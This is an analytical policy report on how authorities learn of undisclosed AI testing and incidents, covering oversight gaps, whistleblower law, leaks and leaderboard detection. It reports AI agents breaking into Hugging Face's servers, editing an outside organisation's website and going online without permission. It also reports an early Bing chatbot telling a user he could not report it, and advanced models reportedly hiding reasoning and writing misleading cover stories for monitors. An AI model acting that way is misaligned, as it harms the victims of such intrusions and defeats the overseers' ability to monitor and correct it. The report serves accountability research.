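The timing makes OpenAI's earlier disclosures look incomplete. In late July, the company said its review so far had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face break-in. That may still be right, since writing on a wiki is less serious than stealing credentials. But The Jerusalem Post's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked German website, company reveals* says that OpenAI initially did not report the episode, so the public account of the agents' actions left out months of activity on another organisation's website.

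On 7 September, three days after the story, the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) adds that the Commission was investigating and had held new powers over AI providers since August. If OpenAI filed its report only after the story appeared, the Commission first learned of the incident from another source and the report only confirmed it.

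The EU's reporting duty is broader than California's. The AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act, although similar future incidents might not be. The same event could therefore be reportable in the EU but not to the emergency office in California, OpenAI's home state.

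The Act's weakness is that companies have to judge which incidents are serious. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September on another security incident at OpenAI, called "RubyGems". A Commission spokesperson said that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before companies have to report it. OpenAI may therefore have had a defensible reason for not filing, but the AI Office had to learn of the incident some other way.

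In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks, according to the dpa-AFX report *KI-Angriffe* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites Euronews reporting that the AI Office was investigating both companies, and says that lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches. The outcome could help settle whether the Act covers models that a company has never put on the market, such as the one most responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

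### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the break-in. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They published their findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. They say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

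The inquiry described the agents in detail. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 of them found the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The inquiry was limited mainly in what it could find out about the company.

The investigators could look at events from 26 June to 13 July. The first message that OpenAI has identified dates from 12 May, so the inquiry covered the last 18 days of a 63-day period. It left out late May, when an OpenAI team saw the first signs, and the week after 13 July, when OpenAI worked out what had happened. Within those dates, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes those as the dates the company had defined as in scope.

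According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, how effectively the company had investigated and fixed the problem, or whether it had acted properly on what it knew at the time.

The inquiry could reasonably be narrow, since it had only six days and the investigators wanted to understand why the models had behaved as they did. But a regulator deciding whether OpenAI should have reported something in May would need the facts that the inquiry left out. The public record of those weeks rests almost entirely on OpenAI's own account.

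METR has since obtained better terms from Anthropic. Their agreement covers transcripts from outside the incident period, allows employees to share confidential information, and lasts eight weeks with an option to extend. It still depends on Anthropic's consent. Either developer could have turned METR away, whereas a carmaker could not turn away a federal investigator.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack. He can ask the questions that METR and Redwood agreed not to ask, but he does not appear to have published any findings. Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI and, according to Mission Local, received little.

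*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 August OpenAI called for the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, was the first major developer to ask for changes to it. There is no public sign that the proposal has become law.

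The proposed wording would cover the Hugging Face break-in and probably most of the Irregular incidents. It might not cover the German website if the agents only edited pages open to the public, because they would not have compromised anything confidential. It also would not clearly cover an agent that goes online without permission but hasn't yet attacked anyone. OpenAI's proposal fits the incident the company had just had to explain, but under it the state would still have missed the signs in May.

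### Who noticed first

Often one party notices a breach and another tells an authority. The table lists the two parties separately, as far as the public evidence allows.

| Incident | First to notice | Likely first source for an authority |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | The victim, although OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble | The victim's report to law enforcement |
| Anthropic's four incidents | The developer | The developer, privately or through its publications |
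| OpenAI's and Meta's incidents at Irregular | The contractor, after Anthropic alerted it to the fault | The developers, privately or through their publications |
| Google's incidents at Irregular | The contractor, after Anthropic alerted it to the fault | The press, unless Google or Irregular had told officials privately |
| The UK AI Security Institute's tests | A government tester | Its own monitoring |
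| The German website | Outside researchers, on the public evidence | The press, or OpenAI's report to the Commission |

The only mandatory report that could have come first is the one OpenAI sent to Brussels about the German website, but The Jerusalem Post's account suggests that OpenAI filed it after Reuters published its story. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the Hugging Face break-in. Those conversations may have given officials details that the public still lacks, but Hugging Face had already reported the crime.

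## What have whistleblowers revealed?

Some OpenAI employees saw signs of trouble in May 2026, weeks before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. As far as is publicly known, none of them told an authority. Employees are often the only people who know that an unreleased model exists and what it has been doing, so they ought to be among the best sources on internal deployment.

Whistleblowers have so far revealed little undisclosed testing. Here, a whistleblower is someone who speaks under their own name or reports through a formal channel, unlike an anonymous source in the press. The clearest AI case is a test Microsoft ran in India in 2022. The public learned which model was involved 19 months later, from a newspaper, and no regulator appears to have acted.

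### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft launched its new Bing chatbot in February 2023, and it soon became notorious for hostile replies. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* then reported that the company had tested the chatbot in public in November 2022, with similar problems. According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot's messages to Gupta, one of the users in India who saw these problems, included the line "You cannot report me to anyone."

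Semafor pointed out that Microsoft did not initially reveal that it had tested the chatbot in India. By the end of February 2023, the public knew about the test, but not that it involved an unreleased OpenAI model.

In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in April 2024, described a test of Bing that Microsoft had run in India. Roose (2024) reported his account in The New York Times. Some OpenAI employees believed that the Indian version of Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft ran the test without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of the two companies that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. He said the board learned of the test from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop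 Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely.

Microsoft at first denied this through its spokesman, Frank Shaw, who said the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Shaw said that "after more research" the company had found that Bing ran "a small flight", meaning a limited trial, which mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. He added that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, though they received approval later. Some readers never saw the correction because newspapers had already picked up the first version. The NZ Herald's copy, for example, has only the denial.

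The denial may have been an honest mistake, since the press office of a company as large as Microsoft may not know which model a search team has mixed into its results. That would still be a problem, because a company can't notify an authority of a test if the people who write its notices don't know about it.

Kokotajlo's evidence was second-hand, since he worked at OpenAI and the test was Microsoft's. If Microsoft had stood by its denial, readers would have had to decide whether to believe a former employee of another company or an official spokesman. Microsoft settled the question through its own research, which no journalist could have forced it to do. An authority with the power to demand records could have forced it, but there is no public sign that anyone told such an authority about the test.

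It is also unclear what an authority could have done. Microsoft has said that the two companies set up the safety board's processes in 2021 and defined capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model's first release. These were the companies' own rules, and California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all came after the test. Microsoft had kept the test from the public and its own reviewers, but nobody has shown that the company broke a legal duty to disclose it.

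According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the India test was among the warning signs that persuaded the directors of OpenAI's non-profit to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a few days in November 2023. The directors therefore knew of the test more than six months before the public did. OpenAI may have known even before the test began. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which says that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test. If so, it is odd that the joint safety board learned of it from reports about Bing's behaviour.

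Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, described the test again in court in May 2026. She said that the model posed minimal risk but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to NeuronFeed. This seems fair. An early GPT-4 in a search engine could insult people, but skipping the same review could matter far more for a model that can break into other companies' servers.

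### Insiders who told a board, a regulator or a court

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which Campbell testified, also produced evidence about another model. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a sworn deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said Altman had once told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no".

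Sworn testimony is better evidence than an interview, because a witness who lies risks prosecution. But Campbell's testimony came out only because Musk, who owns a competing AI company, had sued OpenAI for his own reasons. It also came three and a half years after the test in India, too late for anyone to intervene.

Another OpenAI employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote a memo warning that the company needed to protect its model weights and research secrets from spies. He shared it with the board after what he called a major security incident. By his account, human resources gave him an official warning for doing so, and OpenAI later fired him. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* summarises the interview in which Aschenbrenner said this. His story is one side of a dispute and concerns security, not a hidden test, but colleagues who heard it might reasonably have concluded that taking a concern to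 the board was risky.

In March 2024, Microsoft engineer Shane Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, about harmful images from the company's Copilot tool. The FTC confirmed that it had received his letter but declined to say more, according to Fortune (2024). Microsoft said it had recommended that he use its internal reporting channels. Copilot was already on the market, so his letter didn't reveal an undisclosed product.

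| Insider | What they disclosed | Who heard it | Known official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Microsoft tested an unreleased GPT-4 without prior review | A newspaper | None |
| Murati, 2026 | Altman falsely said lawyers had cleared a model to skip review | Lawyers in a private lawsuit | None |
| Aschenbrenner | OpenAI's secrets needed better protection | OpenAI's board | None |
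| Jones, 2024 | A released product made harmful images | The FTC, Senate staff and Microsoft's board | The FTC confirmed receipt |

No regulator is known to have first learned of an undeclared test from these disclosures. The people who knew about hidden activity spoke to journalists, directors or lawyers, and the one whistleblower who wrote to a regulator was complaining about a publicly available product. Regulators may have received other reports in confidence, so the table does not show that insiders never tell them about undeclared tests.

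### What it costs to speak

OpenAI's standard exit paperwork barred departing employees from criticizing the company, and those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, which put about $1.7 million of his shares at risk. They made up the vast majority of his net worth, according to Roose.

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed these agreements in Vox in May 2024. OpenAI then said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so. It promised to drop the clause and release former employees from it. Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" not to have known.

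The agreements could silence people even if OpenAI never enforced them, because employees could not know that it wouldn't. William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate committee in September 2024 that employees who signed could not tell anyone they had done so. Outsiders who heard no complaints from former staff therefore could not tell whether those staff were content or bound by contract.

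In June 2024, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for an end to such agreements and for a way for staff to raise safety concerns anonymously. Kokotajlo said several signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names because they feared retaliation.

Their lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, pointed out that whistleblower laws traditionally protect people who report illegal activity. In 2024, a company could run a risky test of an AI model without breaking any law, so an employee who reported the test might have had no protection.

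### Who is safe to speak in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, partly closes that gap. It bars a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the law's transparency rules, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and from using a contract to prevent such a report. The employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate.

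A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, finds this definition unclear. Its *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, since the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident. A court may have to choose between that and a narrower reading, which could include only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risk.

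Other employees rely on California's general labour law, which protects anyone who reports a suspected violation of any law to the government. SB 53 created new legal duties, so they can now report violations of those too.

| Who speaks up | Reporting a violation of SB 53 | Reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Protected | Protected |
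| Other employees | Protected by the general labour law | Not protected |
| Contractors and outside evaluators | Generally not protected | Not protected |

The bottom row matters because AI companies often hire contractors to look for dangerous behaviour in their models. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company for a long period might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. A firm that tests models for several developers could not make that argument, and a developer could stop hiring it.

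Early drafts of SB 53 protected all employees, as well as contractors and board members. Legislators narrowed this group between 2 and 5 September 2025, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press (Winshell, 2025). The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told the newspaper that he could not recall the details of the late changes.

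Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said that giving these protections to too many people might lead to more unfair use, and that companies had a legitimate interest in protecting their trade secrets. His argument is weakened by the fact that SB 53 doesn't protect people who go to the press. It protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, and it exempts covered employees' reports from the state's Public Records Act. A contractor who wrote to the Attorney General in confidence would pose little threat to a trade secret.

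Under SB 53, any employee can report a missing transparency report or a misleading public statement about risk, even if no one has been hurt. Winshell's article therefore goes too far when it says that the law protects employees only after harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe. A covered employee who warns of a catastrophe needs "reasonable cause" for the belief, not proof.

SB 53 still sets a very high threshold for a catastrophe: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. LawAI worries that this will deter people from reporting, because the harm from a new kind of AI failure is hard to estimate. An engineer who thinks a model could kill 20 people would not be covered, and one who can't tell whether it could kill 20 or 200 would need legal advice before reporting it.

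An employee who sues need only show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company then has to meet a tougher standard, "clear and convincing evidence", to prove that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can also temporarily halt the retaliation, and must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other staff from speaking.

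The official penalty for retaliation is much weaker. California can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation, while SB 53's other penalties go up to $1 million. The law defines a large frontier developer as one with revenue above $500 million a year, and a company of that size takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. LawAI thinks the threat of a lawsuit for damages could still deter companies, but Tech Policy Press criticises the law for not providing compensatory and punitive damages and expects long court battles over what an employee can recover.

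SB 53 also applies only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model above its computing threshold. In January 2026, LawAI counted two publicly known companies in this group, OpenAI and xAI. Staff at a company that builds capable models with less computation would have to rely on the general labour law.

### Would the law have helped?

If a large frontier developer repeated the India test today, letting a partner run an unreleased frontier model on unwitting users, SB 53 would treat this as deployment unless the partner's main purpose was to develop or evaluate the model. The developer would have to publish a transparency report first. Failing to do so would be a violation, as would skipping a board review if the developer's published safety framework promised one for every new model before anyone outside used it. Any of the developer's employees, including a governance researcher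 like Kokotajlo who did not handle safety incidents, could report either violation to the Attorney General with legal protection.

That would be an improvement on 2022, because the Attorney General could ask the company for its records and would not have to rely on a spokesman changing his account. But the employee would have to go to the state. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency, so an employee who took the story to a newspaper, as Kokotajlo did, could not count on the law's protection.

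In May 2026, the law would have been less help to a member of the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' messages and internet use, if that employee had wanted to warn California. Cal OES later decided that even the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the threshold for a critical safety incident, so OpenAI presumably did not violate the reporting duty by staying silent in May. The employee would have needed to show that OpenAI was breaking some other rule, such as its own safety framework, or else to be a covered employee with reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe. Odd messages on a shared server would have been weak evidence for that.

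SB 53's whistleblower rules therefore miss much the same things as its incident reports. If a company fails to report something the law covers, an employee can report it instead. But if the law doesn't cover an early warning sign, the company doesn't have to report it, and most of its staff have no special protection if they report it themselves.

Reporting inside the company is somewhat easier. Large frontier developers must give covered employees an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any officer a report accuses. This could have helped at OpenAI, where the leaders who handled the July outage missed what another team had seen in May. But anonymity may be hard to preserve. If only six people knew about a test, a manager can probably guess which of them complained, and LawAI notes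 that the law does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to find out.

### Stronger protection for car workers

People who work on cars have broader whistleblower rights than SB 53 gives people who work on AI. Winshell compared SB 53 with the federal whistleblower laws for the aviation, motor vehicle and rail industries and found that the federal laws protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard, even if the hazard has hurt no one and breaks no law. A contractor test-driving a car could report that it keeps drifting out of its lane, but California would not similarly protect a contractor who reported that an AI model keeps attempting to connect to the internet during tests.

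Carmakers' employees can also know about things their employer's data systems have missed. Tesla, for example, apparently learned of at least one of the crashes it reported late because an employee mentioned it. An outside channel lets such employees report what they know if the company does nothing.

Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections in New York's RAISE Act as it stood in January 2026, but the state's general labour law already protects people who report "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", according to Winshell. LawAI adds that the labour law can cover contractors, and that significant harm to even one person is enough. A contractor who spots a dangerous model may therefore be safer reporting it in New York than in California, although California has a law written specifically for AI.

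Employees have less certainty about reporting to the federal government. SB 53 protects reports to "a federal authority" but does not define the term, and LawAI doubts that it includes members of Congress. LawAI also finds that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks, so it is unclear which office an employee should contact. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit*, a legal guide from January 2026, contrasted California's law with "stalled federal proposals".

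The AI Whistleblower Initiative points out that the EU's whistleblowing directive sets deadlines of seven days and three months for responding to a whistleblower. California's SB 53 sets no deadline for the state's Attorney General, so an employee could report an undeclared model, hear nothing for a year, and reasonably conclude that calling a journalist was the only way to get a response.

### The first official count

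California has not yet had to publish a count of whistleblower reports under SB 53. From January 2027, the Attorney General must produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed.

The Attorney General's published figures under SB 53 will be useful but incomplete. An ordinary engineer who reports a violation does so under the general labour law, and SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to include such cases. If the office reviews four reports from safety staff and 12 from other employees in one year, it could publish a figure of four. The Attorney General must also leave out anything that would reveal a trade secret or a covered employee's identity, which may make it hard to tell whether a report concerned an undeclared model or something already public.

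### The OpenAI dismissals

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

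The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, the outside organisation it had invited to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to make sure advanced AI models can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

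Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, because neither side has made public what the researchers shared or what permission they had. OpenAI could have had a good reason. Investigating a cyberattack involves details that would help other attackers, and a company that can't control the release of those details may invite fewer investigators in. But OpenAI has not said which policy the researchers broke, so other employees can't easily work out how to avoid the same treatment.

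METR already knew about the break-in and had published its findings in August, about six weeks before the dismissals became public. On the public evidence, then, whistleblowers did not reveal a hidden test in this case. The case matters more for how it may affect the next investigation.

Outside evaluators depend heavily on conversations with staff. The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, for example, did not cover the warning signs in May. In an inquiry like that, the evaluators' only clue to events outside their remit may be an engineer's remark that something similar happened a few weeks earlier. An engineer who fears dismissal will answer only the question asked. The evaluators could not tell what they had missed, and their report would look just as thorough.

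The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement over safety inside the company. They are not neutral, and no survey or other measurement confirms the effect. It would be difficult to measure because nobody records the conversations that employees decide not to have. Still, three dismissals linked to contact with outsiders are unlikely to have made anyone at OpenAI more willing to talk to them.

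SB 53 protects employees who disclose information to certain recipients, such as the Attorney General and federal authorities, but not to independent evaluators, even ones the company has invited in. A researcher could have legal protection for sending a document to the state but not for giving it to METR, an evaluator that might understand it better.

A company can solve this problem by contract. METR's later agreement with Anthropic, for example, gives employees written permission to share confidential information with the investigators. A legislature could go further by adding accredited evaluators to the list of protected recipients. Employees would then not need their employer's consent, though the evaluators would still need the company to give them access.

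## What have leaks, journalists and outside researchers revealed?

An employee who fears dismissal can still talk to a reporter on condition of anonymity. Reporters and researchers can also learn about a test that a company hasn't announced by requesting government files, finding material the company put online by accident, or examining its products from outside.

The public has learned a good deal through these four routes about unreleased AI models and about how self-driving cars got onto the roads. The routes have rarely exposed a test that a company was required to declare but had hidden from the authorities. In some cases officials already knew about the test, and in others the company didn't have to declare it.

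### Uber's emails in Arizona

American states let people request copies of government records. In January 2017, the journalist Mark Harris asked the California Highway Patrol for all its communications with the self-driving truck company Otto. His request, *CHP and Otto* (Harris, 2017), is on MuckRock, a website for filing and sharing such requests. According to Knight Science Journalism (2014), Harris had earlier used the same method to obtain emails and logs showing that Google had chosen the route and determined the road and weather conditions for a driving test in Las Vegas in May 2012.

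A public records request can only produce records that an agency already holds. The public or another agency can learn of a test from those records, but the agency that holds them must have learned of it some other way.

In August 2016, an Uber executive emailed Arizona Governor Doug Ducey's deputy chief of staff to say that Uber would "start testing some self-driving functionality" that weekend with safety drivers at the wheel. The executive also asked for the name of someone "discreet" in the Phoenix police whom Uber could tell. The Phoenix television station 12 News obtained this email and several dozen others through a records request. The Guardian had obtained the emails the same way, VOA reports, and broke the story in March 2018.

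According to CBS News' *Emails reveal Uber's cozy relationship with Arizona governor*, Uber began testing self-driving cars on Arizona's public roads without informing the public. Governor Ducey's spokesman, Patrick Ptak, called any allegation of secret testing "100 percent false". As proof, he sent Gizmodo a local newspaper article from 15 August 2016, which said that companies were already testing self-driving cars on the state's roads. 12 News also doubted that the cars were a secret, because Waymo's had been on the streets since April 2016 and Ducey had publicly welcomed the technology in 2015.

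Anyone who followed the news in August 2016 could have known that Arizona had self-driving cars, but not that Uber was about to add its own. Uber had, however, told the governor's office by email. The tests were lawful under Governor Ducey's executive order of August 2015, which had no reporting requirements, so Uber told the state more than it had to.

The emails contained much less about how well the cars drove. After a fatal crash in March 2018, The New York Times reported that Uber's cars were falling short of a target of 13 miles per intervention by the driver, while Waymo's averaged 5,600 miles. Differences in roads and in how the companies defined an intervention could explain some of this more than 400-fold gap, but probably not most of it. Arizona didn't require companies to report such figures, so a reporter couldn't count on finding them in the state's files.

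The governor's office says it gave The Guardian the emails in September 2017. The newspaper published its story about six months later, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe on 18 March 2018. Ducey had suspended Uber's testing two days before the story appeared, citing the crash and "disturbing" dashcam footage. The emails played no visible part in his decision.

Records requests are less useful for finding out about AI models, because California's exemption keeps developers' summaries of internal risk out of reporters' reach.

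### Otto's truck in Nevada

In May 2016, Otto ran an 18-wheeler on Interstate 80 outside Reno with nobody in the driver's seat. The public learned about the run from a promotional video Otto made.

Six months later, the online magazine Backchannel reported that Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles had warned Otto beforehand that the drive would break the state's rules. According to the trucking site CDLLife, Nevada required a permit application, proof of 10,000 miles of testing, a $5 million bond, a special red licence plate, and two qualified people in the front seats. Otto decided the month it needed for licensing, modifications and testing was too long, according to Engadget's *Uber's self-driving car partner skirted state rules to get noticed* (2016). Afterwards, one official called the drive "illegal" and threatened to shut down the department's autonomous vehicle programme.

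Otto replied that this wasn't really a test of full autonomy, because an engineer in the back was monitoring the truck. Otto's co-founder, Anthony Levandowski, made much the same argument later that year to defend Uber's cars in San Francisco. Law professors told Backchannel that monitoring might not count unless the person was at the wheel, ready to take over.

Backchannel revealed that Otto had gone ahead with the drive despite a warning and that Nevada couldn't punish it. The regulator already knew about the drive itself. The state's rules, which Levandowski had helped shape while he worked at Google, had no serious penalties for violations.

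The next year, the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 69* (2017) introduced fines of up to $2,500 per violation. It also requires testers to report a crash within ten business days if it injures someone or causes more than $750 of damage. Amendments were already possible before the story came out, so it is unclear how much the publicity mattered. The fine is tiny compared with the $680 million that, according to Engadget, Uber spent to buy Otto a few months after the video. A company that expects a test to be worth more than $2,500 would go ahead even if it were certain to get caught.

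The same law made it legal for a company to operate a Level 4 or Level 5 vehicle with nobody on board, if the vehicle can bring itself to a reasonably safe stop after a failure. Vehicles at these levels can drive themselves without human supervision, at least under some conditions.

### Anthropic's exposed files

Anthropic accidentally revealed its Claude Mythos model in March 2026. The company kept material for its website in a content management system that made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, explains that anyone with some technical knowledge could request the files without logging in. Fortune asked Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, to assess the material. Pauwels counted close to 3,000 files that Anthropic had never published on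 its news or research pages.

One of them was a draft blog post that called Mythos "by far the most powerful" model Anthropic had developed and said its training was complete, according to Fortune's original report, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026). When Fortune asked, Anthropic confirmed that a small group of "early access customers" was already testing the model. It attributed the exposure to human error and blocked access to the files.

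The leaked document and the company's later confirmation are good evidence that a limited release was under way. But Fortune didn't identify the customers or report when they got access or how much computation was used in training. It also didn't report whether Anthropic had told any authority about Mythos, so the leak is not evidence that the company had failed to declare it.

The purpose of the early access was unclear. Anthropic's spokesperson told Fortune that customers had access to test the model, but according to the draft, it was meant to give organisations a head start in protecting their code from AI-driven attacks. The main purpose could determine whether Anthropic had to publish a transparency report under SB 53 at that stage.

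The draft had headings and a publication date, so Anthropic was apparently preparing to announce Mythos anyway. A leak from a company's blog will mostly reveal models the company plans to announce. Fortune would have found nothing about a model meant only for Anthropic's own engineers, because nobody would have needed to write a launch post for it.

Such leaks also depend on luck. Five days after the Mythos story, Fortune reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) that Anthropic had accidentally released the code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Other companies have made similar mistakes. In 2018, a file on Apple's website revealed the names of new iPhones hours before their launch. Nolan points out that AI coding tools now make exposed files easier to find, since they can write scripts that scan documents in bulk. Companies can run the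 same scans on their own websites, so this may not help reporters for long.

An attacker could also have learned from the draft that Anthropic had a model worth stealing, since it described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Fortune told Anthropic about the exposure and published its story after the company had acted. By the next day, copies of the draft had allegedly surfaced online in two versions that differed only in the model's name, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026).

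The damage was probably limited. Anthropic said the files did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. But nobody had picked these files as safe to release, and a different configuration error could have exposed a description of the company's defences.

### Anonymous sources at OpenAI and Anthropic

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reports that both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Some people at the companies want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, while others want to stop training new models.

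The story is strong evidence that this debate is real, because two dozen people are unlikely to have invented it and the companies' published replies don't deny it. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

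The existence of powerful internal models was already public. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face. Axios added that employees were worried about such models and that the companies might never release some of them.

But the story gives officials very little to check. It doesn't name the models, give the date employees began using them, or include any documents or test results. Sources say that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some such deception would be a critical safety incident under SB 53, but without the model's name, a date or a description of the test, California's emergency office couldn't tell whether the companies had to report it.

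Readers also can't judge the evidence by the number of sources alone. If 20 sources heard about the same test result at a staff meeting, they can confirm that someone presented it, but not that the test was sound. Some sources were outside the companies. Readers can't tell how many of the sources had worked with the models themselves.

Daniel Kokotajlo's account of Microsoft's test in India was easier to confirm or deny because he named a product, a country and a model that Microsoft could check. A company can hardly confirm or deny a claim as vague as one that its models are "far more powerful". But anonymous sources have a good reason to be vague. If only 30 people know about a test, publishing a description of it would narrow the search for the source to those 30.

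### Private models on a public ranking

Outside researchers can sometimes detect an unreleased model without help from anyone at the company. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), did this on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. In each "battle", a visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site reveals the models' names after the vote, but companies can enter unreleased models under codenames.

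Singh and colleagues wrote a script that collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025. In most of them, it first asked the models, "Who are you?" It then asked an easy question, such as what the capital of England is, so that both answers should be equally good, and voted for a tie. The site discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the study should have had little effect on the rankings.

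Many models' responses identified the company behind them. For example, 73 responses from a model called "kronus" named Meta or its Llama models. The researchers identified 27 private Meta models on the main ranking, all in March, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. They found another 16 on a separate ranking for models that can interpret images, for a total of 43. Google had ten private models. The researchers couldn't identify the companies behind 14 others.

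A chatbot's description of itself is imperfect evidence of who made it. Some of the codenamed models named OpenAI or Google in their answers but were part of a research project by the ranking site itself, so the researchers had to correct the attribution. Of the 27 models attributed to Meta, 17 gave at least ten responses that pointed to Meta, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Seven others had similar codenames but gave four or fewer such responses each. The figure of 27 could be slightly wrong, but it is very unlikely that Meta was testing only a few models.

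The method can also miss models. If a model appears in a fraction *s* of battles, the chance that it turns up at least once in *n* randomly chosen battles is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. The researchers collected roughly 150 battles a day. A model that appeared in one battle in 1,000 would have a 14% chance of turning up in a day's sample and a 65% chance in a week's. A company could also defeat the method by training its model not to reveal who made it.

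Companies benefit from testing many versions and publishing only the best, because each version's score is partly luck and the best tends to be one that got lucky. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

The company behind the site, now called Arena, disputed the size of this advantage in its reply. It pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. It estimated that testing 50 versions raises a score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the effect fades as new votes come in. It also rejected the charge of secrecy, because its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and any company could enter as many versions as the site had room for.

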